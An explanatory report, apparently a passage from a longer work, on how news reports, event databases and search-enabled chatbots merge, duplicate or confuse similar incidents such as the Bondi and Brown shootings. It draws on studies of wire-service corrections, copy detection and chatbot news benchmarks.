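These gains may not carry over to events that have only just happened. The newspaper articles date from 2006 or earlier, and Yu and colleagues matched them to a copy of Wikipedia from 2020. Some events lacked a page because they were minor, like the killing of a fashion photographer in Manhattan, not because editors hadn't had time to write about them. The test also doesn't single out cases where a similar event from the day before already has a page.

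SEFEL scores each candidate's popularity by how often the same words link to it in Wikipedia. Without this feature, accuracy on the newspaper test fell to 56.9%. But the feature could make recent events harder to match. A new page has few links, so the score will tend to favour last year's attack over today's.

A report can also drop out before the program looks for a matching entry. In *When Inputs Receive No Score*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a web page or post should enter an event catalogue at all. A new earthquake deserves a record before any entry exists, while a safety tip that mentions a known earthquake does not, even though it matches an entry. Some of their systems extracted phrases describing events and then scored them. With the small model Phi-4-mini, this method gave no score to 22% of the items that deserved a record, and changing the threshold could not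 recover them. Asking the same model about the whole item avoided this loss and admitted 99% of the items that deserved a record, but it also admitted 77% of the items that did not deserve one.

### Counting each incident once

Researchers who count attacks need one record per attack, because combining separate attacks into one record makes a city look safer than it is, while splitting one attack into several records makes it look more dangerous.

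The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for research, had annotators build such records by hand for 15 incidents, including the 2016 attack in Nice. *Spanless Event Annotation for Corpus-Wide Complex Event Understanding* (Bies, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes how they combined details from about two dozen documents per incident. In one example, one document says that Shirley Mae Almer died on a Sunday after eating contaminated peanut butter in a nursing home in Brainerd, and another says that a 72-year-old woman died on 21 December 2008 and that her relatives are suing a Brainerd nursing home. The annotators made one record with the name, the date and the cause. If two residents had died that month, the annotators could have given one woman's date of death to the other by the same reasoning.

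The annotators also preferred a few broad records to many narrow ones. For a disease outbreak, they made one record of the illness instead of one per patient. This makes the outbreak easier to understand, but users of the database can't count cases by counting records.

Manual work is slow, and political scientists have long looked for ways to speed it up. Schrodt and Yonamine (2013), in *A Guide to Event Data*, trace such projects to the 1970s. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, uses software to extract who did what to whom from news around the world. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, describe automated collections as notorious for duplicates and for records of events that never happened, and blame much of this on misidentified places and rigid sentence analysis.

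A program that codes each report separately can easily create duplicates, especially since news outlets copy one another's stories. One report of the Bondi attack might produce a record with "gunmen", "Sydney" and 14 December. Another might produce "father and son", "Bondi Beach" and, if the program misreads "yesterday", 15 December. Removing only identical records would leave both in the catalogue.

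A common remedy is to keep only one record for each combination of attacker, target, type of action and date. This removes many repeated reports, but it also removes real events. If a rebel group bombs three army posts in one day, the database will show a single bombing. The loss is greatest on the most violent days, because a day with twelve such attacks looks the same as a day with one. In the United States, where the Gun Violence Archive records roughly 100 incidents a day, a filter that distinguished shootings only by country and date would delete nearly all of them. That filter would still count the Bondi attack in the example above twice, because the dates differ.

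### Matching by distance, time and type

A more flexible method, MELTT (Matching Event Data by Location, Time and Type), allows small differences in place and date. Donnay, Dunford and colleagues introduced it in *Integrating Conflict Event Data* (2019) to find records in different databases that might describe the same event. The researcher sets the maximum distance and number of days allowed between two records. The program then checks whether their event types are compatible, using a table that translates between the databases' categories, so that "bombing" in one can match "remote violence" in another.

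The developers conceived the tool in 2015 for a project on political instability, according to START, a research consortium on terrorism. Others have since adapted it, including Douglas, Basel and colleagues, who work on conflict and food security (*Integrating conflict data for enhanced analysis*, 2024).

Donnay and colleagues combined four databases for Nigeria in 2011, Libya in 2014 and South Sudan in 2015, and found that each missed a substantial share of events. Those gaps make combining the databases worthwhile, but when a database lacks the right record, its nearest record may belong to a different attack, as with a missing entry in Wikipedia.

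An invented example shows what the choice of window does. Gunmen attack a bus station on Monday and a market 3 km away on Tuesday. Three databases have one record each:

- P records the bus station attack correctly.
- Q records the market attack correctly.
- R records the bus station attack on the right day but places it at the town hall, 2 km from the bus station and 5 km from the market.

The event types match, so they don't help. This table shows which records a program would join if it treated every pair inside the window as one event.

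| Pair | Difference | Same attack? | Window of 1 km, same day | Window of 2 km, same day | Window of 5 km, one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and R | 2 km, same day | Yes | Separate | Joined | Joined |
| P and Q | 3 km, one day | No | Separate | Separate | Joined |
| R and Q | 5 km, one day | No | Separate | Separate | Joined |
| Attacks counted | | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The narrow window splits the bus station attack in two, and the wide one merges both attacks. The middle window gives the right count, but only because R's error happened to be small. If R had placed the bus station attack 4 km away and dated it Tuesday, P and R would be further apart than P and Q. Any window wide enough to join P and R would then also join P with Q, the record of the market attack. The program would need something else to tell the two attacks apart, such as the victims' names.

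The risk of a false match also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a city of 500 square kilometres has one shooting a day on average, and the shootings are spread evenly and independently. The expected number of other shootings inside a window is:

(1/500) × π × r² × d

Here r is the radius in kilometres and d is the number of calendar days covered, which is 1 if the dates must match and 3 if they may differ by one day. The result is 0.006 for the 1 km window and 0.47 for the 5 km window, which is 75 times as large and means the chance of at least one unrelated shooting inside the window is about 38%. Shootings cluster in particular districts and weeks, so the risk is higher in those places and times. In a rural area with one shooting a year, the wide window would rarely merge unrelated shootings, and it would catch more duplicates with badly recorded locations. A single window for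 a whole country is therefore likely to be too wide for its cities or too narrow for its countryside.

Some reports don't give a location precise enough to measure distances. *Spatiotemporal Lattice-Constrained Event Linking and Automatic Labeling for Cross-Document Accident Reports* (2026) matches anonymised accident reports to official records. Its system checks whether one place or period contains the other, so a report that names only a city is consistent with a record that names a district in that city. The system ranked the right record first 41.5% of the time and in the top five 77.3%.

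The method labels a case automatically only if the best match has a high probability and a clear lead over the next best. This covered 77.7% of cases, with 97.5% accuracy among the high-confidence answers, and people reviewed the rest. Requiring a clear lead is a sensible precaution when two similar accidents are both in the catalogue. If the catalogue contains only the earlier accident, that entry may have no close rival, and a report of the new accident could be matched to it by mistake.

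### Language models as coders

Gu and colleagues tested whether language models could take over this work from the trained experts who do it for the Global Terrorism Database. The experts sorted 500 documents from February 2022 into 371 sets, each about one event. The researchers then had several programs sort the same documents.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Sets identical to the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
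| Word weights, as in the existing system | 0.19 | 0.09 | 12 |
| Embeddings | 0.89 | 0.51 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, comparing pairs of documents | 0.36 | 0.35 | 105 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after dividing documents by event | 0.65 | 0.66 | 203 |

The embedding method added a document to a set only if the similarity was above 0.859, so it made few merge errors but missed about half of the documents that belonged together. GPT-4o-mini reproduced far more of the experts' sets, but only after the researchers had it divide news digests into separate events. It still got 168 of the 371 wrong. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

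The experts also used the model's suggestions when filling in details such as the country, the target and the number of people killed. This cut their time by 25%, and they accepted about 60% of the suggestions. They accepted the suggested country 92% of the time but the suggested location only 40% of the time, partly because the instructions did not say how precise a location should be. Location is often the most important detail for telling apart two attacks in the same country.

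When a report didn't contain a detail, most of the models left the field blank only about a quarter of the time and otherwise supplied a value. When the document was a digest of several events, GPT-4o-mini sometimes recorded details from the wrong one.

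## How do errors in early news reports spread and mix incidents?

Programs that group or link reports depend on the details in those reports, and the earliest reports are often wrong. Many early reports come from news agencies, also called wire services, which sell their stories to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, so hundreds of outlets can publish the same mistake. A mistake about the time, place or cause of an event can make two incidents look like one.

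### From the first alert to the correction

Reuters has traditionally covered major breaking news in stages. It sends an alert of about 80 characters, follows it within five or ten minutes with a paragraph or two called a newsbreak, and publishes a longer "Update 1" within half an hour. Each update replaces the one before it, but the alerts and the newsbreak stay on subscribers' screens, so at the end of the day subscribers see the first version next to the last one. A new series of updates usually starts at midnight local time, so an attack late in the evening may produce two series with different dates.

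The corrections policy in Reuters' *Criteria 6.5* distinguishes three ways to handle errors. A correction fixes an error that affects a story's meaning or credibility, a refile fixes a minor slip, and a withdrawal, or "kill", removes a story too flawed to correct. Editors must explain the change in a line at the top of the story. They may not use an update to overwrite a mistake, and the update after a correction gets a new story number so that the correction stays visible.

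Under this policy, errors in some details that help tell similar events apart count as minor. A wrong weekday in the first sentence, a wrong age or a faulty conversion to Greenwich Mean Time (off by two hours in the policy's example) normally requires only a refile, unless it distorts the meaning. Few investors would care about such an error, but a single wrong weekday could lead a program comparing attacks on two consecutive days to match a report to the wrong attack.

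News agencies can withdraw a story quickly. In April 2011, the Associated Press (AP) reported that General Electric would repay a $3.2 billion tax refund, then withdrew the story 35 minutes later because it was based on a hoax press release, according to KUNC's *AP Kills Story Based On Fake Press Release About GE's Taxes* (2011). But an agency can delete a story only from its own products. Reuters' staff have to ask customers to remove copies from other websites.

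Wire-service customers often leave the uncorrected version of a story online. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, counted 149 AP corrections in one month and found that uncorrected versions of more than half of those stories were still on other sites. Poynter also describes a July 2017 AP story about the murder of the journalist Pavel Sheremet, which said that attackers had beaten another journalist, Volodymyr Volovodyuk, to death. Volovodyuk had survived. AP corrected the story after six days, but the false version stayed on the websites of The Seattle Times, ABC News and Fox News, among others.

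Errors in agency stories persist mainly because subscribers paste the stories into their own publishing systems, which cuts the copies off from corrections to the original. Automatic posting doesn't necessarily help. Poynter (2011) reported that Reuters could not edit the wire stories that its own website posted automatically, so it had to delete any with a substantial error.

### How much news is copied

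Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008), in *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, compared 2,207 domestic news items from five British newspapers with the agency copy available at the time. They found that 30% of the items repeated material from agencies or other media almost word for word, and another 19% relied mainly on it. Only 1% credited an agency. The researchers thought it unlikely that reporters had got the same facts and quotations from the original source, since most journalists look at agency copy on a subject before writing about it.

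News is also copied quickly online. *The Production of Information in an Online World*, which covers everything French news media published online in 2013, found that a quarter of news stories reappeared elsewhere in under four minutes and that only 33% of the content was original. A withdrawal after 35 minutes would be too late to prevent many such copies.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for passages that closely matched an article from another outlet. It found a match for 18.9%. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many articles' matches. In a labelled sample of 150 matching pairs, 52 were agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner and 22 were other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches, caused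 by text such as login pages.

Agencies also reuse one another's work, mostly in new words. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 articles it had received from foreign agencies. They concluded that 52% of the Slovenian articles reused foreign material, and only 4.4% of the matches were between one sentence and one other.

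That 52% may be too high. The program counted two sentences as a match if their embeddings were similar enough, and it found 8,432 matches. In 4,428 of them, the Slovenian agency had written its article before the foreign one arrived, so the agency can't have copied it. Kuntur and colleagues removed those, but some of the remaining matches could be sentences that just report the same facts. In the sentences with the most matches, the repetition came from standard phrasing for closely related events. Reports of similar events can therefore look copied even when they were written independently.

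### The fire at the Kennedy Library

On 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people. At almost the same time, a fire broke out at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library in Boston's Dorchester area. For a few hours, police and news outlets treated the fire as a possible third attack.

- Just before 3 p.m., the bombs exploded. Someone reported the fire six minutes later, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Boston’s JFK library fire caused by careless smoker, not terrorists* (2013), which cites The Boston Globe.
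- At around 4:30 p.m., reports of a third explosion came in, according to CBS News' *BPD*.
- That afternoon, Police Commissioner Ed Davis discussed the library as one of three incidents at a press conference. The police then began playing down the connection almost immediately, as Dorchester Reporter's *‘Suspicious’ fire at Kennedy Library remains under investigation* recounts.
- By 6:05 p.m., Davis had held a second press conference and said that reports of a link "could be premature". He described the incident as either a fire or "an incendiary device", according to Dorchester Reporter's *Police probe possible link between JFK fire, marathon explosions*.
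- On 16 April, the library announced in its *Statement on April 15 Fire at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library* (2013) that police were still investigating the cause.
- Later in April, the fire department ruled the fire unintentional. The most likely cause was careless disposal of smoking material, according to the JFK Library (2013).

The mistake was understandable because the fire started within minutes of the bombings, in a famous building, and one library employee told the Dorchester Reporter that he had heard "definitely an explosion". Visitors there for a tour had not heard an explosion.

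Davis's first statement also lost its caution as it spread. He said investigators did not know whether the incidents were linked (Firehouse, *Fire at JFK Library Under Investigation*, 2013) but were treating the fire as if it were related (CBS News). The news site Newser ran the headline "Boston Police Confirm 3rd Blast at JFK Library". The first correction was still misleading because its phrase "an incendiary device" suggests that someone started the fire on purpose.

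This was an error about which incidents belonged to the series of attacks. The opposite happened with the shootings at Brown and in Brookline, which seemed unrelated at first but turned out to be connected. In both cases, closeness in time and place was a reason to look for a connection, but not enough to tell whether one existed.

Several outlets corrected their stories about the library but left parts of the error online. CBS News changed its headline, but the page's web address still refers to a third explosion. Newser's *Boston Library Fire May Be Unrelated to Bombs* (2013) has a corrected headline and text, but the old headline remains in the address and next to the photograph. A program that extracts information from addresses or captions could still extract the error.

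KTAR's *Boston Police* (2013) still mentions an explosion at the library and puts the fire about 90 minutes after the bombings, or close to 4:30 p.m. The writer probably mistook the time of the first reports for the time of the fire. The headline calls the fire the "Harvard incident", although the library isn't at Harvard. The page also quotes a tweet about a suspicious package near Harvard station, so the headline may combine the two incidents.

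The dates on surviving pages can mislead too. King's *Incident at JFK Library Does Not Appear Related to Marathon* reported Davis's correction for a New England television channel, but the video on the page has a publication date of 26 January 2014. A program that relied on this date could record a second fire at the library, nine months after the real one.

### Why agreement among outlets can be weak evidence

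Suppose each news source has a 20% chance of getting a particular fact wrong. If five sources check it independently, the probability that all five are wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If four of them copy the fifth, the probability is 0.2, the same as for a single report.

A reader should give five independent reports more weight than one report and four copies of it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a fire is connected to a bombing, or odds of 1 to 9. If a source reports a connection 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, each independent report multiplies the odds by 4. After five independent reports, the odds are 1,024 to 9, and the probability of a connection is 99%. After one report and four copies, the odds are only 4 to 9, and the probability is 31%.

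A little independent checking doesn't change the result much. If each of the four other outlets copies the first report 90% of the time and otherwise checks for itself with the same 20% error rate, the probability that all five are wrong is 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2)⁴, or about 0.14.

Reuters' *Standards & Values* advises staff that two or more sources are better than one, and forbids them to write "sources" when they have only one. The Kennedy Library case shows that outlets can depend on the same source even when they don't copy each other. Every reporter at Davis's first press conference could have quoted him accurately and still relied on the same unreliable source.

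Language models, like readers, can become more likely to accept a false claim when the same report is repeated. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reports. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

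When the researchers added a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story, the results for Llama 3.2 and phi4 did not change significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting any of the false claims, but it also stopped accepting true ones. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, because it had accepted 64% of the false claims when given only one report. All four models are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may handle copies better.

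### How shared errors reveal copying

One outlet is much more likely to have copied another if they share an unusual mistake than if they agree on a true fact, which both may have got right independently. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turns this idea into a method for databases that contradict one another.

In their basic model, each detail has one true value and n equally likely false ones, and a source gets it wrong with probability ε. A copier takes the other source's value with probability c and otherwise reports independently. Two independent sources give the same wrong value with probability ε²/n. If one copies the other, the probability is cε + (1 − c)ε²/n, which is usually far higher. The table shows the results for an error rate of 0.2, ten possible false values and a copying probability of 0.8.

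| What two reports give for a detail | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the true value | 0.640 | 0.768 | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.004 | 0.161 | Multiplied by 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | 0.071 | Divided by 5 |

Suppose two articles cover the same ten details. They share six true values and two false ones, and differ on the other two. The odds of copying rise by a factor of about 190 (1.2⁶ × 40² × 0.2²). If the odds were 1 to 9 before the comparison, the probability of copying is about 95% after it. If all eight shared values had been true, the probability would be about 2%.

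This requires knowing which values are false, which is often what the reader wants to find out. Dong and colleagues' program therefore starts by assuming that the most common value is true. It uses this assumption to estimate which sources copy, gives copied values less weight and counts again, repeating these steps until the answers stop changing.

The method works better on databases with many entries in common than on breaking news. Two short reports on a fire may share only four or five details, too few for a reliable estimate. Reporters can also share an error because they got it from the same official, such as Davis. The program would then infer copying between reporters who had never read each other's work. Discounting their agreement would still be right, because their reports about the link were not independent evidence.

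Comparing the text directly is simpler, but it fails when someone rewrites a story. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program found 92% of reprints with light edits and none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. They therefore tried a second test, which measures how much of a later report r is missing from an earlier report o:

N(r | o) = number of items in r that are not in o / number of items in r

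The items are names, dates, numbers and quotations. If a later report has 20 items and 16 of them appear in the earlier one, N is 4/20, or 0.2. The program flags the later report as a copy if N is below 0.4. This test caught 91% of the articles reworded by phi4 and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 11 of the 63 cases in which two articles drew on the same source, such as an agency story or a press release, because journalists had usually added names and figures of their own.

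A high value of N doesn't show that a report confirms the earlier one, either. The median N was 0.68 both for independent reports of the same event and for reports of different events. A system that counted every report with new details as a confirmation could therefore use an article about one fire to confirm a claim about another.

### Updates, errors and second events

A later report may give a different number because the event has developed, the first report was wrong, or the later report is about another event. When the number of injured at Brown rose from eight to nine, the new number replaced the old one. AP's report of Volovodyuk's death was false from the start, and the correction replaced it too. But if one report gives two dead at Brown on Saturday and another gives 15 dead at Bondi on Sunday, both numbers remain true and neither should replace the other.

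Ye, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *GLOBESUMM*, studied how language models handle contradictions when summarising news. Their collection has 4,687 articles in 26 languages about 370 events. They sorted the contradictions by cause and gave each type a rule:

- Time updates arise as facts come in, for example when the number killed by floods in Rwanda rose to 129. The summary should use the later information and leave out the earlier.
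- Perspectives differ when, for example, Israeli and Palestinian accounts describe the same military operation. The summary should present both neutrally.
- Cultural discrepancies come from language or local conventions, such as giving one grant in euros and in Korean won. The summary should reconcile them.
- Inherent errors are mistakes in an article, such as rating a hurricane 5 on the Richter scale, which measures earthquakes. The summary should correct them.

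Another category covers contradictions with other or unknown causes. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 50 pairs of articles and judged 90 of the 93 solutions it proposed to be correct. However, they had already checked by hand that the articles in each set were about the same event, so the rules have no category for contradictions caused by articles describing two different events.

The rule for time updates becomes risky without that check. If the reports on Brown and Bondi were grouped together, a model that followed the rule could take 15 deaths as the new toll and drop the earlier figure of two. The summary would then describe one shooting, with no sign that there had been a second. The rule also depends on the later article having the newer information, but an outlet may publish an old agency story hours after others have published the update.

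Wording can help show whether a report updates an earlier event or describes a new one. "The death toll rose to 129" refers to an earlier number for the same event, while "another shooting" introduces a new event. News agencies also mark their stories as updates or corrections, but newspapers often lose these labels when they remove the agency's credit and cut the opening lines of a reprinted story. If the labels are missing, a system can compare the place, the starting time and the victims' names. When a first report gives none of these, it is safer to keep both numbers, each with its source and time, than to let one overwrite the other.

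An old report can make people believe in a second event that never happened. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites the "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as an example of false information spreading from source to source. United had filed for bankruptcy in 2002. In September 2008, a newspaper story from that time resurfaced online without a clear date, and investors sold the airline's shares because they believed it had just filed again.

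## How often do chatbots with web search confuse recent events?

Chatbots that search the web sometimes confuse recent events, but the main studies of their mistakes don't count such cases separately. These studies measure how often chatbots get news questions wrong and, less precisely, why. In one test from February 2026, 12% of the answers were wrong, and confusion between events could explain only some of those errors.

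### Grok after the Bondi attack

In December 2025, Grok mixed up the shootings at Bondi Beach and Brown University while reporters were still establishing the facts of both. Gizmodo's *Grok Is Glitching and Spewing Misinformation About The Bondi Beach Shooting* (2025) first reported that Grok seemed to be confusing the two. Engadget's *Grok is spreading inaccurate info again* credited Gizmodo and added that Grok's latest replies still mixed them up.

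Neither article quotes any of these replies, so it's unclear what kind of error Grok made. It may have merged the attacks, attributed a detail of one attack to the other, or described Bondi to someone who had asked about Brown. Engadget's mention of "the latest replies" suggests its writer looked at Grok's answers too, but the two articles are not fully independent evidence.

Gizmodo's other examples suggest a more general fault. Grok answered a question about the technology company Oracle with a summary of the Bondi attack, and a question about the abortion pill mifepristone with information about taking acetaminophen during pregnancy. If Grok was attaching the wrong material to all sorts of questions, the same fault could have led it to answer a question about Brown with facts about Bondi, and the similarity of the two attacks may have mattered little. Grok's developer, xAI, sent Gizmodo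 an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies" and did not explain the problem.

Some of Grok's other errors about Bondi clearly had causes other than confusion with a second event. Grok repeatedly said that a man called Edward Crabtree had disarmed one of the gunmen, when it was Ahmed al Ahmed. The false name came from a website registered on the day of the attack, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. Grok at first gave al Ahmed's name, then switched to Crabtree after a user gave it the website's made-up article. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* recounts that a Belgian fact-checker found several signs that AI had produced the site, including an author photo that changed whenever the page reloaded.

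Grok also misidentified pictures, according to a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. It described the video of al Ahmed tackling the gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, mistook a photo of al Ahmed for one of an Israeli hostage, and identified another scene from the attack as footage of a cyclone. These are failures to recognise an image, and a cyclone has little in common with a shooting, so they provide little evidence of whether Grok can separate two similar news reports.

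### Six chatbots and 2,100 questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how accurately chatbots answered questions about the day's news from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish and the French-language service for Africa. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then wrote 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service about details such as a number, a place or a quotation. This made 2,100 questions over the two weeks.

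Six models answered every question using their own web search, and 88.1% of their 12,600 answers were correct. The models needed search because their training data ended before the events. On the US and Canada questions, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

Four of the models also answered questions that contained a deliberate mistake. The last two columns of the table show how often they still chose the correct option and how often they noticed the mistake.

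| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct when the question contained a mistake | Noticed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

Grok 4 came second on ordinary questions two months after the Bondi errors. This doesn't show that xAI had fixed the version on X, because the researchers tested Grok through an API, and xAI gives Grok different instructions in different products.

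The multiple-choice format also made the task easier. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without answer options. Accuracy on 850 matched answers was 86.9% with options and 70 to 71% without. If a model finds the death toll of the wrong shooting and that number isn't among the options, the mismatch can prompt it to search again. People asking chatbots about the news don't normally provide answer options.

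### Where event confusion could appear among the errors

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories.

| Type of error | Answers | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure: found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Source divergence: used a relevant but different source, with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| Answer formatting: had the right information but gave the answer in a faulty form | 137 | 9.2% |
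| Inference override: preferred its own reasoning to the evidence | 123 | 8.2% |
| Entity misbinding: gave a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
| Reading comprehension: misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| Temporal misalignment: confused time periods or used old information | 27 | 1.8% |
| Qualifier binding: lost a word such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

None of these categories is specifically for answers about the wrong event. If a model gave Bondi's death toll when asked about Brown, the error could count as source divergence, entity misbinding or even retrieval failure. The categories are also approximate, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors and chose three different labels for 9.4%.

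Source divergence looks most like event confusion, but it includes many other errors. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article said 7%, while GPT-5 found another site that said 10%. That is a disagreement about one fact, with no events to confuse. Another question asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir during floods. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, where the BBC had about 180,000. The lower number was probably an early count for the same flood. (It wasn't among the options, and GPT-5 chose 10,000.)

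The best evidence that models confuse stories comes from the Russian questions. Suzgun and colleagues report that models often found a different article about the same person or a related topic and answered from that. They describe this mistake as especially prominent in Russian, where retrieval failures made up 48.8% of errors, or about 100 answers, but they don't say how many of those failures were of this kind.

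Even a published example can be hard to classify. A BBC Russian article reported that Nihad Ganiyev, an Azerbaijani fighting for Russia, had signed a contract listing "tank division, infantry, grenadier". GPT-5 answered "tank division, infantry, driver", citing another outlet's report about a Nihad Rzayev and treating the two surnames as variants of the same name. GPT-5 confused two similar cases if Rzayev and Ganiyev are different men, but if they are the same man, the outlets reported his contract differently.

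The same problem comes up with dates in a Turkish question about which memorial ceremony a provincial governor faced criminal complaints for attending. According to the BBC, the ceremony was on 4 February 2021. GPT-5's response gave its source's date as 4 February 2023 and chose the closest option, 6 February 2023. GPT-5 may have confused ceremonies from two different years, misread the year, or found an article with the wrong year.

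Models could also tell two similar events apart. NASA held two fuelling rehearsals for its Artemis II Moon mission in February 2026, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was asked why the first had ended early. After an initial search, it searched specifically for the early February rehearsal and correctly answered that a hydrogen leak was the cause. This was easier because the question mentioned both rehearsals and specified which one had failed. Someone who had heard of only one rehearsal would probably just ask what went wrong with it.

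Confusion may be more common in local news. Accuracy was 79.3% on the Hindi questions, compared with 89 to 91% for the other services, and the Hindi failures often involved village-level incidents or local administration. When a search engine has no report of a small incident, its closest match may be a report of a similar one elsewhere. A linking program can likewise choose the wrong attack when the right one is missing from its catalogue.

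### When the question already mixes things up

A user who has merged two events may ask about one that never happened, such as how many people the gunman at Brown killed at a Hanukkah celebration. A good answer would point out the mistake. Suzgun and colleagues' false-premise test is similar. They took questions about real US and Canadian news from four days, changed one fact in each, for example by naming the wrong person or giving the wrong timeline, and added a sixth option for rejecting the question. Each of the four models answered 100 of these altered questions.

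One altered question was about the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., with the false premise that he had died at 84. His father, the civil rights leader, had died. GPT-5 gave the son's name and did not mention that he was alive. Another question was about the identity of the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. One of the wrong options described the nine people who had died, so a model that chose it would have confused two groups within the same event.

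Detecting the mistake and choosing the right option were partly separate abilities. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the mistakes but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 detected fewer mistakes but answered more questions correctly, because its searches often found the right facts anyway. Someone who has confused two events would probably benefit more from a warning than from a correct detail, which alone would leave the confusion in place.

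GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and its accuracy was 19%, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. The questions were designed to mislead, so these numbers don't show how often ordinary users would get such answers. The researchers give no separate result for questions that combined two real events.

### Errors after finding the right page

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a search succeeds. Their project, TREK, uses 144 English questions about facts that change, such as who holds a record, taken from three existing tests. Most need several steps of reasoning. With web search and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.3%.

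For each wrong answer, they tried to find the stage at which the model went wrong:

1. They check whether the search returned the pages known to contain the answer, or other pages with the same information.
2. If it did not, a language model judges the search queries. Poor queries count as a pre-retrieval failure, and reasonable queries that found nothing useful count as a retrieval failure.
3. Whatever the result so far, the original model tries the question again with only the correct pages. If it still gets the answer wrong, the failure is one of interpretation.
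4. If it gets the answer right, it tries once more with the correct pages and everything from the original search. If it now gets the answer wrong, the failure is distraction.

A wrong answer can therefore originate either before or after the model reads the pages. Human reviewers agreed closely with the program's labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.93). But a single rerun is a limited test, because a model that sometimes gets a question wrong by chance could fail at the last step even if the extra pages didn't mislead it.

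Failures after retrieval were much more common than failures in searching. They appeared in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's reviewed errors and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while search failures appeared in 27.8% and 23.1%. The percentages and significance tests imply that the researchers reviewed only 18 errors for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. In 13 of GPT-5.4's errors and 20 of Gemini's, the search had found the necessary evidence. This is fairly strong evidence about these two models on these questions, but it comes from 33 wrong answers.

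### Pages that are relevant but about something else

Hu and colleagues then tested what kinds of pages mislead models. They turned off web search and gave three smaller models the correct pages along with up to 20 distractors. Some distractors were outdated, and others had the wrong scope, meaning they answered a slightly different question. For a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards in any role, an outdated page might name two sound engineers who once shared the record, while a page with the wrong scope might name Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists.

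The researchers also made fake pages. Some were old reports with new dates, and others were correct reports with a name or number changed.

| Pages given to the model | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% | 63.9% | 56.8% |
| With outdated and wrong-scope pages | 55.6% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| With fake pages as well, web addresses shown | 43.1% | 43.1% | 34.8% |
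| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Replacing about half of the outdated pages with wrong-scope pages lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 9.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 16.7), though the true effect could be small. The drop was 5.4 points for GLM and 2.1 for Qwen. GPT-5.4-mini did about as well with 20 outdated pages as with five, so the type of distracting page mattered more than the number.

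A report on a similar event is a distractor of this kind. It has the right subject and gives the right sort of answer, but for a different place or time. The researchers made their wrong-scope pages by changing one condition in the question, which could be the place or time. But they don't give separate results for place and time, and their questions were about facts that change, so the test is only indirect evidence about similar events.

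When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. The model was therefore relying partly on dates to choose between pages, and dates help little when reports of two attacks appear on the same weekend.

One possible remedy is to have the model discard unsuitable pages before it answers. With fake pages present and web addresses visible, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. With only outdated and wrong-scope pages, its accuracy fell slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%. Qwen showed the same pattern, but GLM's accuracy rose in the second case. A model may find it easier to reject a page with a suspicious address than an honest page about something else.

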